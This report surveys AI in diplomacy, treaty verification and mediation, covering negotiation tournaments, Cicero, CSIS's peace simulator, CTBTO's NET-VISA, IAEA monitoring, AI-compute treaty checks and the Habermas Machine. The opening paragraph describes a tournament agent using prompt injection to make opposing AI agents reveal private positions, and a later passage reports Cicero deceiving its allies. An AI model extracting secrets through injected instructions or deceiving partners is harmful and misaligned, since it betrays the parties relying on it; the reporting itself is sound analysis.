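To study what makes an AI negotiator good, researchers at MIT and Johns Hopkins ran more than 180,000 negotiations between AI agents designed by people from over 40 countries. PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026) reports that warm agents did better than ruthless ones, whose opponents often walked away. The overall winner reasoned through its preparation before each of its nearly 400 negotiations. Another strong entrant got opponents to reveal their private positions through prompt injection, which means slipping instructions into a message so that the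 other AI obeys them. A government that leaks its limits this way could lose much more than a company, which may overpay for shopping carts.

### Cicero and the board game Diplomacy

The best-known AI negotiator, Cicero, came from Meta, a company with no diplomatic customers. Announced in 2022, Cicero plays the board game Diplomacy, in which seven players control the European powers of the early twentieth century. Players negotiate in private, then reveal their moves simultaneously, and nothing forces them to keep their promises. Cicero's planning module predicted what the other players would do, partly from what they had said, and chose Cicero's moves. A language model then wrote messages that fitted the plan.

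Cicero played 40 games in an online league against people who did not know it was an AI. It scored more than twice the average and placed in the top tenth of players who had entered more than one game. But Meta described Cicero's play as human-level, and some players were better.

Meta funded Cicero as a research project and released the code. Noam Brown, one of Cicero's lead researchers, moved to OpenAI in 2023 and worked on models that reason before they answer, so some of the expertise went into general models. No foreign ministry appears to have adopted Cicero.

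Cicero, Meta's AI for playing the board game Diplomacy, would have been a poor fit for a commercial negotiation product. Diplomacy has a fixed map and a clear winner, and a player who betrays an ally can start again with strangers the next day. Meta had tried to make Cicero honest, but Peter Park and colleagues (2024) found games in which it deceived its allies.

### What diplomats have now

The Futures Lab at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, has built one of the most advanced public tools for real diplomacy. Its Ukraine-Russia Peace Agreement Simulator first appeared in February 2025. The Economist's *AI models could help negotiators secure peace deals* explains how the lab made it:

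1. Researchers collected 374 peace agreements and ceasefires, along with media analysis of the war.
2. They had 45 experts play a strategy game in which Russia, Ukraine and their allies work out a deal.
3. They asked specialists how much the two sides valued different concessions, and gave all this material to a language model.

A user enters preferred outcomes on territory, security, justice and the economy. The model drafts an agreement and rates, from one to ten, how acceptable each part would be to Russia, Ukraine, the United States and Europe. CSIS gave the tool to Ukrainian, American and European negotiators, but not to Russian ones. There seems to be no public evidence that its ratings matched what the governments would accept, or that the tool affected the talks.

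The Pentagon's AI office has funded the lab's experiments, although WBGO's *Is AI the future of America's foreign policy?* (2025) does not give the amount. CSIS lists the peace work next to projects on the future American army and navy. The work therefore has a paying customer, but that customer is military and represents one side of a negotiation.

The lab's tests suggest that diplomats can't use just any general model. Researchers put tens of thousands of questions about crises to eight models. GPT-4o and Claude chose force in fewer than 17 percent of scenarios, while some others escalated in up to 45 percent. When the researchers asked one model about deterrence in the Arctic, its answer treated deterrence as policing and speculated about arresting Indigenous people for throwing snowballs. The models date from early 2025 or before, and current ones would probably not make that mistake.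 The differences in how readily models recommend force are more worrying, because a diplomat who sees only one model's advice would not notice them.

Harvard's Belfer Center has a broader project called Computational Statecraft, originally named MOVE 37 after a surprising move by AlphaGo (Belfer Center's *Computational Statecraft*). Digital Watch's *How AI Is Transforming Diplomacy and Conflict Management* (2026) covers a session in New Delhi at which the team described plans that include software to research the parties, track their positions, test strategies and transcribe talks as they happen. As an example of the need for such tools, Gabriela Ramos, a former UNESCO official, said her staff had to process 55,000 comments while 193 countries negotiated UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics. The team gave a demonstration in April 2026, but it is still building tools and interviewing diplomats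 about their working methods.

In July 2025, climate negotiators from nine African countries used software from ComplexChaos, a Silicon Valley start-up, at the campus of the UN's climate change secretariat in Bonn. It helped them set priorities and find common ground before the next round of talks. In the World Economic Forum's *How AI helps diplomats scale inclusion in global climate negotiations*, the company's founders report that 91 percent of participants found insights they would otherwise have missed and that coordination took 60 percent less time. The founders have an obvious interest in reporting good results, and they mention no comparison group. The task was also easier than getting opponents to agree, because the countries had similar interests and were preparing together.

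None of these three projects has published a budget, so nobody can compare them properly with Pactum. ComplexChaos has private investors, including a venture fund backed by Bill Gates and Jeff Bezos, so some investors see a possible return in tools for cooperation. But its founders describe the same coordination problem in business strategy and city government, where they might find more customers.

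Foreign ministries mostly use AI for office work. The US State Department has an internal chatbot, StateChat, that helps staff draft, translate and summarise. *AI-Powered Diplomacy* (Slunkin, 2025) reports that Britain's Foreign Office uses a language model to draft replies to routine consular emails, and that Ukraine's foreign ministry has an AI-generated spokesperson for consular news. Slunkin, a former diplomat, urges the State Department to work with technology companies on models made for negotiation. This suggests that the department doesn't already have good ones, unless they are secret.

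### Why nobody can say which diplomat is best

One explanation for the lack of a superhuman diplomat is weak demand, and another is that nobody knows how to score one. Pozniak and Sania (2026), in *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap*, searched 79,954 records of research on AI, its governance and related subjects, and found only 12 papers that evaluated AI for foreign policy. Seven used substitutes such as the board game Diplomacy, and the other five covered subjects such as escalation in war games and bias over disputed territory. Both researchers belong to the Harvard project, so they have a reason to emphasise the gap. Twelve papers is still very few, even though the search may have missed some because it screened mainly titles and abstracts, and governments may have tests that they keep secret.

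The first difficulty is the small number of cases. CSIS could gather only 374 peace agreements, from very different conflicts. Pactum's software has conducted more than 130 times as many negotiations, many of them over the same few terms. Nobody can rerun peace talks to see whether different advice would have produced a better deal, whereas an engineer at Meta can test a change on millions of users.

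Records of diplomatic negotiations are also secret. Treaties are usually public, but training a model requires the failed offers, each government's instructions to its negotiators, and what each side would have accepted, which is the material states are least willing to release. Negotiators deliberately misrepresent their positions, so even a complete transcript would not show what they wanted.

The outcome of a negotiation can take years to judge. Stefan Heumann, who runs a think tank in Berlin, told NPR that many people saw the Munich agreement of 1938 as a step away from war. A scoring system that rewarded signed agreements and peaceful borders would have rated it highly that October, but Germany occupied the rest of the Czech lands less than six months later.

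Finally, the parties disagree about what counts as success. Suppose an expert panel scores two draft ceasefires out of ten on security and territory. Draft A gets 8 and 3, while draft B gets 5 and 7. If security counts for 70 percent of the total, A wins by 6.5 to 5.6. If territory counts for 70 percent, B wins by 6.4 to 4.5. AlphaChip's designers also had to decide how much congestion should count against wire length, but they all wanted a faster chip. Choosing the weights for a ceasefire is a political act because they are part of what the two sides are fighting over.

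Pozniak and Sania propose testing smaller tasks instead. An evaluator could check whether a system identified every party's stated position, cited its sources correctly or spotted an obligation hidden in a draft. The evaluator could also give the same task to diplomats alone, to AI alone and to diplomats using AI. AI may already be superhuman at some of these tasks. No person could read and sort 55,000 comments as quickly as a current language model can, although someone would still need to measure the model's accuracy. The parties may be unable to agree on whether a system is better at diplomacy as a whole.

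In the investment rule, poor scoring lowers the chance of success and raises the cost, because developers can't tell whether a change has helped. Even a rich customer would have trouble buying a superhuman diplomat, so the lack of one is weaker evidence for the claim about demand than it first appears.

### Will business build these tools anyway?

A commenter on an online forum objected to Forethought's proposal to speed up tools for cooperation. The commenter expected companies to want AI for negotiating mergers and other deals, so most such tools would appear without help from donors. One of the proposal's authors accepted that there would eventually be a market for the tools, but replied that getting them sooner could still matter and that they might not be among the most profitable things to build.

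Pactum's success supports part of the objection, since companies really are paying for AI that reaches agreements. But they started with shopping carts. A merger is closer to a treaty than a supply contract is, because it is rare, secret and complicated, yet it still has some features that treaties lack:

| | Supply contract | Merger | Treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| If one side breaks it | Courts can award damages | Courts can award damages or force completion | Usually no court can compel a state |
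| Common scale | Money | Mostly money | None that all sides accept |
| Past cases | Thousands at one large company | Many, with private records | Few, with secret records |
| Client | A purchasing department | A board that answers to shareholders | A government with rival ministries, a legislature and voters |

Enforcement is probably the most important difference between commercial negotiation and diplomacy. The political scientist James Fearon (1995) gave two main reasons why states fight when a settlement would spare both of them the cost of war. States have private information about their strength and resolve and an incentive to bluff, and they often can't commit to keeping a deal. Better bargaining software might help with the first problem by finding offers that both sides prefer to fighting. It does little for the second, because two governments can know which deal they want and still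 not trust each other to honour it. They need a way to check compliance, which Docusign's customers can do using their own invoices.

Negotiation software is harder to build for diplomacy because the terms have no common scale. A purchasing program can convert a discount, a payment date and a delivery charge into dollars and search for the best combination. CSIS had to ask specialists how Russia and Ukraine might trade territory against security, and the specialists were guessing at the preferences of governments that had strong reasons to hide them. A country also can't replace a difficult neighbour the way a company can replace a difficult supplier.

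Uncertainty about what the client will accept makes it hard to set limits in advance. Walmart's buyers can tell the chatbot which terms they would accept, but a foreign minister may not know what the legislature will ratify until the talks are over, and may change position after an election or a battle.

Some kinds of diplomacy resemble business negotiation much more than others do. Trade negotiators bargain over tariffs on thousands of products, measure the results in money and can sometimes take disputes to a panel. Talks on fishing quotas or climate finance also involve quantities that software can trade off against each other. Commercial tools should therefore reach economic diplomacy well before they are much use in negotiating a ceasefire or an arms treaty.

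General models will probably carry over from business to diplomacy more than negotiation software does. Summarising documents, comparing drafts, translating and preparing for an opponent's arguments are much the same work in a merger and a treaty. ComplexChaos built on OpenAI's models, which many other customers had already paid for. The objection holds for much of a diplomat's preparation, and a ministry can get that help for the price of a subscription and some secure computers.

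An AI tool that helps one side negotiate doesn't necessarily help both sides cooperate. A government could use it to find an opponent's weak points or to bluff more convincingly, and Pozniak and Sania warn that states may rush to adopt such tools to gain an advantage. If many ministries rely on the same few models, they could make the same mistake in the same crisis. Most commercial demand is for software that serves a single client, and a neutral mediation tool is harder to sell.

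Of the things a diplomatic AI system needs, businesses are least likely to supply the records of past negotiations. A company can adapt a general model cheaply, but only governments hold the cables and failed offers needed to train it on how real talks go and to test whether it has learned. Slunkin suggests that the State Department start training models on declassified archives and completed negotiations.

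## Treaty verification

After two governments agree to a treaty, each needs to know whether the other is complying. Verification means gathering evidence that would reveal a violation. Inspectors want full access, but a state that lets them into a missile factory may also reveal how good its missiles are. A useful verification tool therefore has to detect violations while revealing little else.

Few organisations would ever buy a treaty verification system. Pactum can sell its negotiation software to any large company, while the customers for verification are governments and a handful of treaty bodies. Most of them have no reason to buy until an agreement exists or looks likely, so a company could wait decades for its first sale.

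### How a sensor network finds a nuclear test

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty prohibits all nuclear explosions. It opened for signature in 1996 but is not yet in force, because nine of the 44 named states that must ratify it first have not done so, including the United States, China and Russia. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) exists only as a preparatory commission in Vienna, but it already runs a global monitoring network. CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists 293 certified stations out of a planned 321. Some measure vibrations in the ground, others detect sound in the oceans and the atmosphere, and the rest collect radioactive particles and gases.

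Underground tests are difficult to identify because earthquakes shake the ground too. Analysts detect and locate each event, then work out what caused it. An explosion pushes rock outwards in all directions, whereas an earthquake makes blocks of rock slide past each other, so the two send out different mixtures of waves. Analysts can also rule out a test if the event was tens of kilometres down, because nobody can bury a bomb that deep. Radioactive xenon leaking from the ground can confirm that an explosion was nuclear. The CTBTO gives this evidence to governments, which draw their own conclusions.

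NET-VISA, a statistical system that CTBTO uses, finds and locates events but does not diagnose their cause. Arora, Russell and Sudderth, in *NET-VISA* (2013), explain why even this is hard. The stations report many thousands of possible signals a day, and as many as 90 percent are noise. Nobody knows exactly how fast waves travel between any two points on Earth, so it is often unclear which signals belong together. NET-VISA deals with them as follows:

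1. Existing software flags a possible signal whenever the recent shaking at a station is much stronger than its longer-term average.
2. NET-VISA treats each signal as the possible first wave from an event, and proposes a place and time for that event.
3. It calculates which stations should have recorded such an event, when and how strongly, and compares this with what they did record.
4. It adjusts the events and reassigns signals between them to find a more probable explanation, and drops any event that noise would explain better.

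The calculation uses Bayes' rule:

P(events | signals) ∝ P(events) × P(signals | events)

The left-hand side is the probability of a set of events given the signals. It is proportional to how likely those events were beforehand, multiplied by how likely they would be to produce these signals.

Suppose the odds of an event at some place and time are 1 to 10,000. Three stations then record signals at the expected moments, and each signal is 100 times more likely if the event happened than if it did not. The odds become 100 to 1 in favour. But a fourth station, which would detect such an event 95 percent of the time, records nothing. That result is 20 times more likely if there was no event, so the odds fall to 5 to 1. Older methods typically ignored stations that recorded nothing.

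NET-VISA learns where events are likely from past events, nearly all of which are earthquakes. A government could test a bomb somewhere that never has earthquakes, so Arora and colleagues spread 0.1 percent of the prior probability evenly over the whole planet. Strong signals can then outweigh a location's low prior probability.

### The measured gain

Arora and colleagues compared NET-VISA with the software CTBTO was already using, and CTBTO then ran its own evaluation. In both evaluations, the correct answers were the events that human analysts had confirmed.

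| Period | Events confirmed by analysts | Missed by older software | Missed by NET-VISA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven days in 2009 | 832 | 252 | 96 |
| Three months in 2012 (CTBTO) | 7,898 | 1,977 | 1,084 |
| 27.5 hours after Japan's 2011 earthquake (CTBTO) | 1,078 | 331 | 216 |

NET-VISA missed about 60 percent fewer events than the older software in the first test and 45 percent fewer in CTBTO's three-month test. It did this without reporting many more false events. After the Japanese earthquake, 14 of NET-VISA's reports matched nothing on the analysts' list, compared with 461 from the older software.

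When the analysts' list is the answer key, a real event that NET-VISA finds and the analysts missed counts as a false alarm. Arora and colleagues therefore also checked both lists against an American catalogue that draws on many more stations. It contained 132 events in the continental United States that week. The analysts had found 4 of them, and NET-VISA found 19.

On that measure NET-VISA is superhuman, at least at detecting small events in this network's data. It locates them less accurately than the analysts do, with an average error of 93 kilometres compared with their 33. People must also still check its reports, because about half of those it produced in later daily use matched nothing on the analysts' final list.

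NET-VISA adds fewer events to the finished list than the software comparison suggests, because analysts were already catching many of the events the older software missed. *Interactive analysis perspective on the implementation of the NET-VISA* (Ali, Qorbani and colleagues, 2023) found that adding NET-VISA to the daily routine increased the number of events on the analysts' list by about 4.6 percent. The extra events matter mainly for detecting small or deliberately muffled tests. The network detected all six declared nuclear tests of this century, according to a CTBTO statement (2025), and it did so with the older software.

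### Sixteen years to full adoption

Commercial demand had almost nothing to do with NET-VISA. The CTBTO invited machine-learning researchers to a workshop in 2009 and helped pay for the resulting project. Amazon contributed computing time through an education grant.

A version was running continuously at CTBTO's data centre by June 2012, according to a conference abstract by Arora. From January 2018, all the analysts used it to look for events the older software had missed. A committee of member states did not approve it as the starting point for the analysts' work until 2025. If 2012 was the feasibility date, the investment delay was about six years for partial use and 13 for full use.

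Most of this delay seems to have come from caution rather than lack of money. *Status of NET-VISA Toward the Operational use for Nuclear Explosion Monitoring* (2023) explains that the automatic lists are the first of the data centre's products that would point to a suspicious explosion. The older software also had a perfect record on North Korea's tests. Some people asked whether a system trained on earthquakes would overlook a test in a quiet region, but CTBTO's staff found that the unusual location barely lowered NET-VISA's score for North Korea's 2013 test. Consistency was also a concern, because earlier versions relearned their statistics every week from the previous 60 days. *Software Engineering Aspects of Modifying and Enhancing NET-VISA* (Shashkin, Khukhuudei and colleagues, 2025) describes replacing these statistics with averages over roughly five to ten years.

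A trading firm that halved its errors would have no reason to wait so long, because it can test a forecast against the market within minutes. The CTBTO has had only six real nuclear tests to learn from and must satisfy 187 member states.

CTBTO's budget was about $139 million in 2025 and is the same for 2026. Meta earns that much from advertising in about five hours. By the end of 2025, member states had paid only 84 percent of the dollar part of their contributions for the year, down from 95 percent a year earlier. CTBTO's *Background Document by the Provisional Technical Secretariat* (2025) puts the organization's total budget since 1997 at about $3.1 billion, some 80 percent of it for verification. Isomorphic raised more than that total, $5 billion, in a single funding round in November 2026.

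National governments pay for related research. For example, the US National Nuclear Security Administration funded *Analysis and Optimization of Seismic Monitoring Networks with Bayesian Optimal Experiment Design* (2024). One of the researchers later joined Susquehanna, a trading firm that can use the same statistical skills more profitably. SIGVISA, a possible successor to NET-VISA, works directly from the recorded waves instead of a list of detected signals. In *Signal-based Bayesian Seismic Monitoring* (2017), its average location error was a quarter that of existing systems, but CTBTO has not adopted it.

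### Watching nuclear plants

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert material from civilian nuclear plants to weapons. Cameras record what happens between inspections. The IAEA maintained more than 1,300 of them in 2021. Inspectors have to review the footage, most of which shows nothing of interest.

Machine learning can pick out the moments that nuclear inspectors should watch. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) reports that the agency authorised such a system at seven facilities in Canada and validated it for one in Japan. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre has built a related tool for EU nuclear inspectors. Its *How does AI strengthen nuclear safeguards?* (2026) reports that the tool cut the number of events inspectors had to examine in one six-month period from 700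 to 11.

That saves a lot of time, but it doesn't show that the tool is better than an inspector at catching a diversion. The Joint Research Centre says the tool still spots everything that matters, but it gives no results from any test with staged violations, and real violations are too rare to test the tool on.

Public bodies had to build this tool themselves. Its developers, Rocha, Ruuska and colleagues, list the lack of pretrained models among the difficulties. Footage from inside nuclear plants is confidential, so commercial developers have little chance to train on it.

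Funding for treaty verification is also tight. *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (IAEA, 2025) allocates €171.4 million to nuclear verification in 2026. The IAEA's member states froze the overall budget, with no increase for inflation, although the agency expects to inspect more material and facilities. Funding for new technology is especially vulnerable. The IAEA's *Enhancing capabilities for nuclear verification* explains that the regular budget covers core work such as inspections, while improvements depend heavily on additional contributions from member states.

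Better software also does not help where inspectors cannot go. In February 2026 the IAEA stopped all verification on the ground in Iran, its director general told the board that June (IAEA 2026).

### What an AI agreement would need to check

No treaty yet limits AI development in a way that inspectors could check. If states wanted one, computing would be the easiest thing to monitor, because training a powerful model takes a lot of it. If two countries agreed to cap training at 10²⁶ arithmetic operations per model, one AI chip from 2023, running at a realistic 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, would need about 8,000 years to reach the cap. A developer with 30,000 chips could reach it in about three months, but the chips would draw roughly 40 megawatts, almost twice the power available to the computers at XTX's new data centre in Finland, and a site that size is hard to hide.

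Inspectors would want to know where the chips are, which buildings hold large numbers of them, and what they are computing. The available methods differ widely in how ready they are:

| Task | Method | State of development | Main source of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find large data centres | Satellite images and power records | In use | Satellite customers, including armed forces |
| Locate chips | Sales records, inspections and signal timing | Basic versions exist | Chip makers and governments |
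| Confirm what software a chip runs | Signed reports from secure hardware | On sale, but open to physical tampering | Cloud customers |
| Check a training run | Repeating random parts of it | Research | Universities and charities |
| Check a run without seeing the model | Zero-knowledge proofs | Far too slow for large models | Cryptocurrency companies and public research |

Signal timing can show the maximum distance between a chip and a trusted server, because no signal travels faster than light. A chip that answers within 10 milliseconds can be at most 1,500 kilometres away. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built optional software that could use response delays to estimate which country a chip is in.

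Checking the computation itself is harder. Yonadav Shavit (2023) proposed that chips occasionally store a fingerprint of the model they are training. The developer would later give inspectors a record of the whole run, and the inspectors would repeat randomly chosen segments to check whether the results matched the fingerprints. If a developer had falsified 50 of 1,000 segments, repeating 60 at random would catch it about 96 percent of the time, using 6 percent of the original run's computation. But the inspectors would need access to the model and its training data, unless a secure facility that both sides trusted did the work.

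Money for designs meant specifically for treaties comes mostly from charities, such as the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and public research agencies, such as Britain's ARIA. There is no published total for the whole field.

### Requests from the companies and resistance from states

In July 2026 people who build frontier AI asked for more of this work in an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". The letter requested American support for an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in Willison, 2026). It had 1,134 signatories on the day it appeared, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), and 1,324 by early August. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

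The request did not specify an amount, and it is unclear how much money has followed. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI as saying it hopes to contribute to work led by the US government. The signatories' employers could afford to develop many of the tools themselves, but a company that paid for them would gain little unless its rivals accepted the same checks. This is why the signatories turned to a government.

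The British think tank Chatham House doubts that the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, want an enforceable agreement. It argues that the United States has no incentive to constrain its AI industry through a treaty when it could regulate at home, and that Washington currently prefers to shield the industry from regulation. It says China cannot accept checks that give outsiders access to confidential models and training processes. Each country hopes that winning the race will bring a decisive strategic advantage. Chatham House suggests that lasting rules may emerge only after a crisis.

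A method that checked a training run without revealing the model would weaken China's objection as Chatham House describes it, but not America's, which is about whether a treaty is worth having at all. The letter shows that many people in the American industry disagree with that policy, but they do not set it.

### Useful tools that other customers paid for

Some of the technology that treaty inspectors need already exists because somebody wanted it for another purpose. The IAEA buys commercial satellite images, including radar images that can be taken through cloud and at night, and can choose them directly from a provider's online catalogue. Epoch AI, a research organisation, uses satellite images and building permits to estimate the size of American AI data centres.

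Private demand only partly accounts for satellite imagery, because armed forces and intelligence agencies are among its biggest buyers. In 2022 an American intelligence agency awarded the satellite company Maxar a contract worth up to $3.2 billion over ten years. A government with that much influence over a supplier can also restrict what others see. In March 2025 the United States temporarily cut off Ukraine's access to some commercial images, so a treaty body would be unwise to depend on one country's companies.

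The cloud computing market has paid for secure hardware. Banks and hospitals want to use rented computers without letting the owner read their data, so chip makers sell processors that encrypt the data they process and issue a signed report of the software they are running. An inspector could use the same reports to check that a data centre was running only permitted programs.

Designers of commercial products mostly assume that nobody will tamper with the machine, but a state that wanted to break a treaty would own the building and have months to work on the chips. In October 2025 academic researchers built a device for less than $1,000 that could extract secret keys from Intel and AMD server processors. They showed that stolen keys could also undermine the secure mode of Nvidia's AI chips. Treaty inspectors would need tamper-resistant cases, seals and regular visits on top of what cloud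 customers buy.

Cryptocurrency companies have spent heavily on zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a statement without revealing the information behind it. A payment system can use one to show that a transaction is valid while hiding the amount. In principle, a developer could prove that a training run had followed the rules without showing anyone the model. But Kasra Abbaszadeh and colleagues (2024) needed about 15 minutes to prove a single training step for a network with 10 million parameters. Large language models can have tens of thousands of times as many parameters, and training them takes many steps.

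These by-products reduce C in the investment rule because a treaty body only has to pay to adapt them. They help least with the parts that only treaties require, such as equipment that two hostile governments both trust.

### Which comes first, the tool or the treaty?

The 1963 test ban is some evidence that missing verification tools prevent treaties. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which they could check from a distance. They did not ban underground tests, because they could not agree on how many inspections it would take to tell those tests from earthquakes. The Americans wanted at least seven a year, and the Soviets would allow no more than three.

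Poor monitoring also counted against the full test ban when the US Senate refused to ratify it in 1999. Arora and colleagues hoped that better monitoring would improve the treaty's chances. Since then the network has grown and its software has improved, but the Senate has not ratified the treaty, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. Doubts about monitoring were at most one obstacle among several.

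The test ban also shows how a treaty creates demand for tools. Governments set up CTBTO and began funding its global network only after they had agreed on the text, and CTBTO then commissioned NET-VISA. Signatures were enough to create a paying customer, even though the treaty still lacks the ratifications it needs to enter into force. EARTH Magazine's *Beyond the bomb* reports that the preparations were supposed to take three years but had lasted almost 20. Some tools still can't come into use because CTBTO may carry out on-site inspections only once the treaty is in force. Until then, it has to practise with field exercises.

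A hypothetical example shows why the market does not supply inspection equipment before states sign an AI treaty. Suppose a company could sell $200 million of this equipment if a treaty were signed. Its design has a 50 percent chance of working, and a working design would raise the chance of a treaty from 10 to 20 percent. Expected revenue is 0.5 × 0.2 × $200 million, or $20 million, which is less than the $40 million development cost, so the company will not develop the equipment. If the treaty would be worth $10 billion to society, the project's expected benefit is 0.5 × 0.1 × $10 billion, or $500 million, but the company cannot charge anyone for making the treaty more likely.

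Governments can fund verification technology before a treaty exists if they want the information for their own security. The US Defense Department was already paying for a worldwide network of seismographs before the 1963 test ban treaty, because it wanted to know about Soviet tests whether or not they were legal. American export controls could also create a market for tracking AI chips without a treaty. A bill introduced in Congress in 2025 would require exported AI chips to have a way of confirming their location. But China would be unlikely to accept a tracker designed to enforce American rules against it, so a treaty would need a design that both countries could inspect.

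## Mediation and arbitration

A mediator helps the sides in a dispute reach their own agreement, while an arbitrator hears them and decides. Companies have long paid to settle small claims quickly, so there are obvious customers for AI arbitration, but hardly any for AI that mediates between hostile groups. Google DeepMind built the best-known AI mediator as a research project.

### The Habermas Machine

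Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, introduced the Habermas Machine. They named it after Jürgen Habermas, a German philosopher who thought that rational people who deliberate under ideal conditions will come to agree. It works like a mediator who speaks to each person privately and then proposes something they might all accept. In the main trials, groups of about five people in the UK used it to discuss questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16:

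1. Each person spends five minutes writing an opinion in private.
2. A language model drafts 16 statements that try to express the group's common ground.
3. A second, smaller model reads each person's opinion and predicts how that person would rank the drafts.
4. The system holds a simulated election with the predicted rankings. It repeats the process to produce several winning drafts.
5. The group ranks these drafts, and each person criticises the winner in writing.
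6. The system uses the criticisms to write revised statements. The group ranks those too, then chooses between the best revised statement and the original winner.

The election compares drafts in pairs. Suppose draft A would lower the voting age, draft C would keep it at 18, and draft B would try a lower age in local elections first. Two people prefer A, then B, then C. Two others prefer C, then B, then A. The fifth prefers B, then A, then C. B beats both A and C by three votes to two, so it wins even though only one person ranked it first. But if three people had ranked A first, A would have won however much the other two disliked it. That is a problem in a peace negotiation, where an outvoted party can go back to fighting.

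In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) point out that designers could give minorities more weight by changing the voting rule. They also report that the simulated election did more than any other part of the system to produce statements that people endorsed.

### What the trial showed

The experiments involved 5,734 people. To compare the system with human mediators, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each to mediate. The mediators were trained and could earn a bonus for writing the statement the group preferred. The groups preferred the machine's statement 56 percent of the time and the human's 44 percent. The machine's statements were longer, but people still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers controlled for length.

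This doesn't show that the Habermas Machine is superhuman, because the mediators were ordinary members of the public. Nobody seems to have tested it against professionals. But it writes a statement in seconds, while the human mediators took several minutes.

The researchers measured agreement as the gap between the shares of a group on each side of a question. A group that splits four to one scores 80 − 20, or 60 points. After using the machine, groups scored about 8 points higher on average. In one set of groups, the share that was unanimous rose from 23 to 39 percent. Groups that only read one another's opinions did not move closer together. But opinions also converged when a human mediator's statement won, so this method of mediation may explain the change more than the AI does.

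Tessler and colleagues also ran an online citizens' assembly with 200 people representative of the British population. Opinion shifted in a consistent direction on five of nine topics. For example, support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60 to 75 percent. Views on Brexit did not change.

These results provide little evidence about mediation between enemies. The participants were paid volunteers who lost nothing by agreeing, and the researchers had removed questions that might provoke offensive comments. A government at war has secrets to protect and supporters who may punish it for making concessions. The Habermas Machine also can't check facts, so it would treat a bluff as a sincere opinion.

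Some critics object to the goal itself. Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, examines the idea of democracy that DeepMind built into the system. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises Volpe's argument that aiming for consensus may conflict with free deliberation, and that Habermas never wanted discussion organised around reaching it. A practical worry is that a system that rewards approval may favour vague statements that do not address the real dispute.

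### Use in real conflicts

There is no public record of a government or peace organisation using the Habermas Machine itself. In January 2026 its developers listed the technical and theoretical work still needed before public bodies could rely on it. *Habermolt* (2026) extends the idea by having AI representatives deliberate for people, because most people won't spend the time that reading and replying takes.

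Michiel Bakker, one of the Habermas Machine's lead developers, also worked on a project that used related methods with Israeli and Palestinian peace activists during the war in Gaza. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (Konya, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025) describes the project, which ran from April to July 2024. Israeli Jews, Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza, and Palestinian citizens of Israel first held separate online discussions about their values and the lines they would not cross. About 120 people then took part in a joint discussion in Hebrew, Arabic and English.

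Participants wrote short statements and voted on each other's. Software then ranked each statement by its approval in the group that liked it least. If 98 percent of one side and 50 percent of the other accept a statement, it scores 50. If 72 percent of one side and 70 percent of the other accept a statement, it scores 70 and ranks higher, although its average is lower. Unlike the Habermas Machine's election, this rule stops a large group from outvoting a small one. GPT-4 condensed the highest-ranked statements into a short list, people from both sides reviewed its wording, and everyone voted on the result.

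At least 90 percent of each group backed five demands to world leaders, and everyone's top priority was an immediate ceasefire and the release of all hostages. Five messages to people in the region had at least 84 percent support. The most popular message recognised both peoples' right to self-determination, with at least 96 percent support in every group. The least popular called for an end to occupation and settlement expansion. Konya and colleagues warn that methods like theirs tend to favour bland statements over ones specific enough for a peace agreement.

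The participants had also chosen peace work as a career or a cause, so they were far easier to bring together than the two governments or Hamas. The project produced a joint letter for campaigners to use, and there is no evidence that it changed any leader's position. Its clearest benefit was speed, since the language model took a few hours to do a kind of drafting that can take months.

The project ran on Remesh, a platform that companies use to question customers and employees. The United Nations has held more than 60 discussions on it since 2020, including one during ceasefire negotiations in Libya. The UN's Department of Political and Peacebuilding Affairs now has a platform that lets officials consult up to 1,000 people at once in their own dialects. In Sudan, the peace organisation Build Up has reached thousands of people with automated WhatsApp conversations, according to *AI: Hope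 or Hazard for Peace?*. Until March 2026, another organisation, Principles for Peace, tested a tool that suggests strategies to mediators and donors.

Most of these tools help mediators learn what the public wants, and none proposes terms to the commanders who can stop the fighting. They also depend on governments and donors for money. UN DPPA's *Multi-Year Appeal 2025 Annual Report* (2026) describes "unprecedented demand" for mediation and related work in 2025 and "a marked drop in voluntary contributions".

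### Disputes that companies pay to settle

Online marketplaces have automated dispute handling for much longer. In a 1999 pilot project, a mediator handled about 200 complaints from eBay users by email. By around 2010, eBay and its payment company PayPal were handling some 60 million disputes a year, and software settled about 90 percent of them without human help. Specialists call this online dispute resolution and describe the technology as a "fourth party" that works alongside the mediator (*A Framework for AI-Supported Mediation in Community-based Online Collaboration*, 2025).

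Most of that software followed simple rules. A buyer chose a complaint, such as an undelivered parcel, from a list. The software suggested a remedy and gave the seller a deadline to reply. If the two could not agree, the company could decide the case and refund the buyer. If each dispute would otherwise have cost $5 in staff time, settling 54 million automatically would save $270 million a year.

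The marketplace's power over sellers mattered as much as the software. From 2016 the European Union ran a free public platform for disputes between consumers and online sellers, but sellers could ignore it, and most did. Only about 200 cases a year reached a body that could help resolve them, and the EU closed the platform in July 2025.

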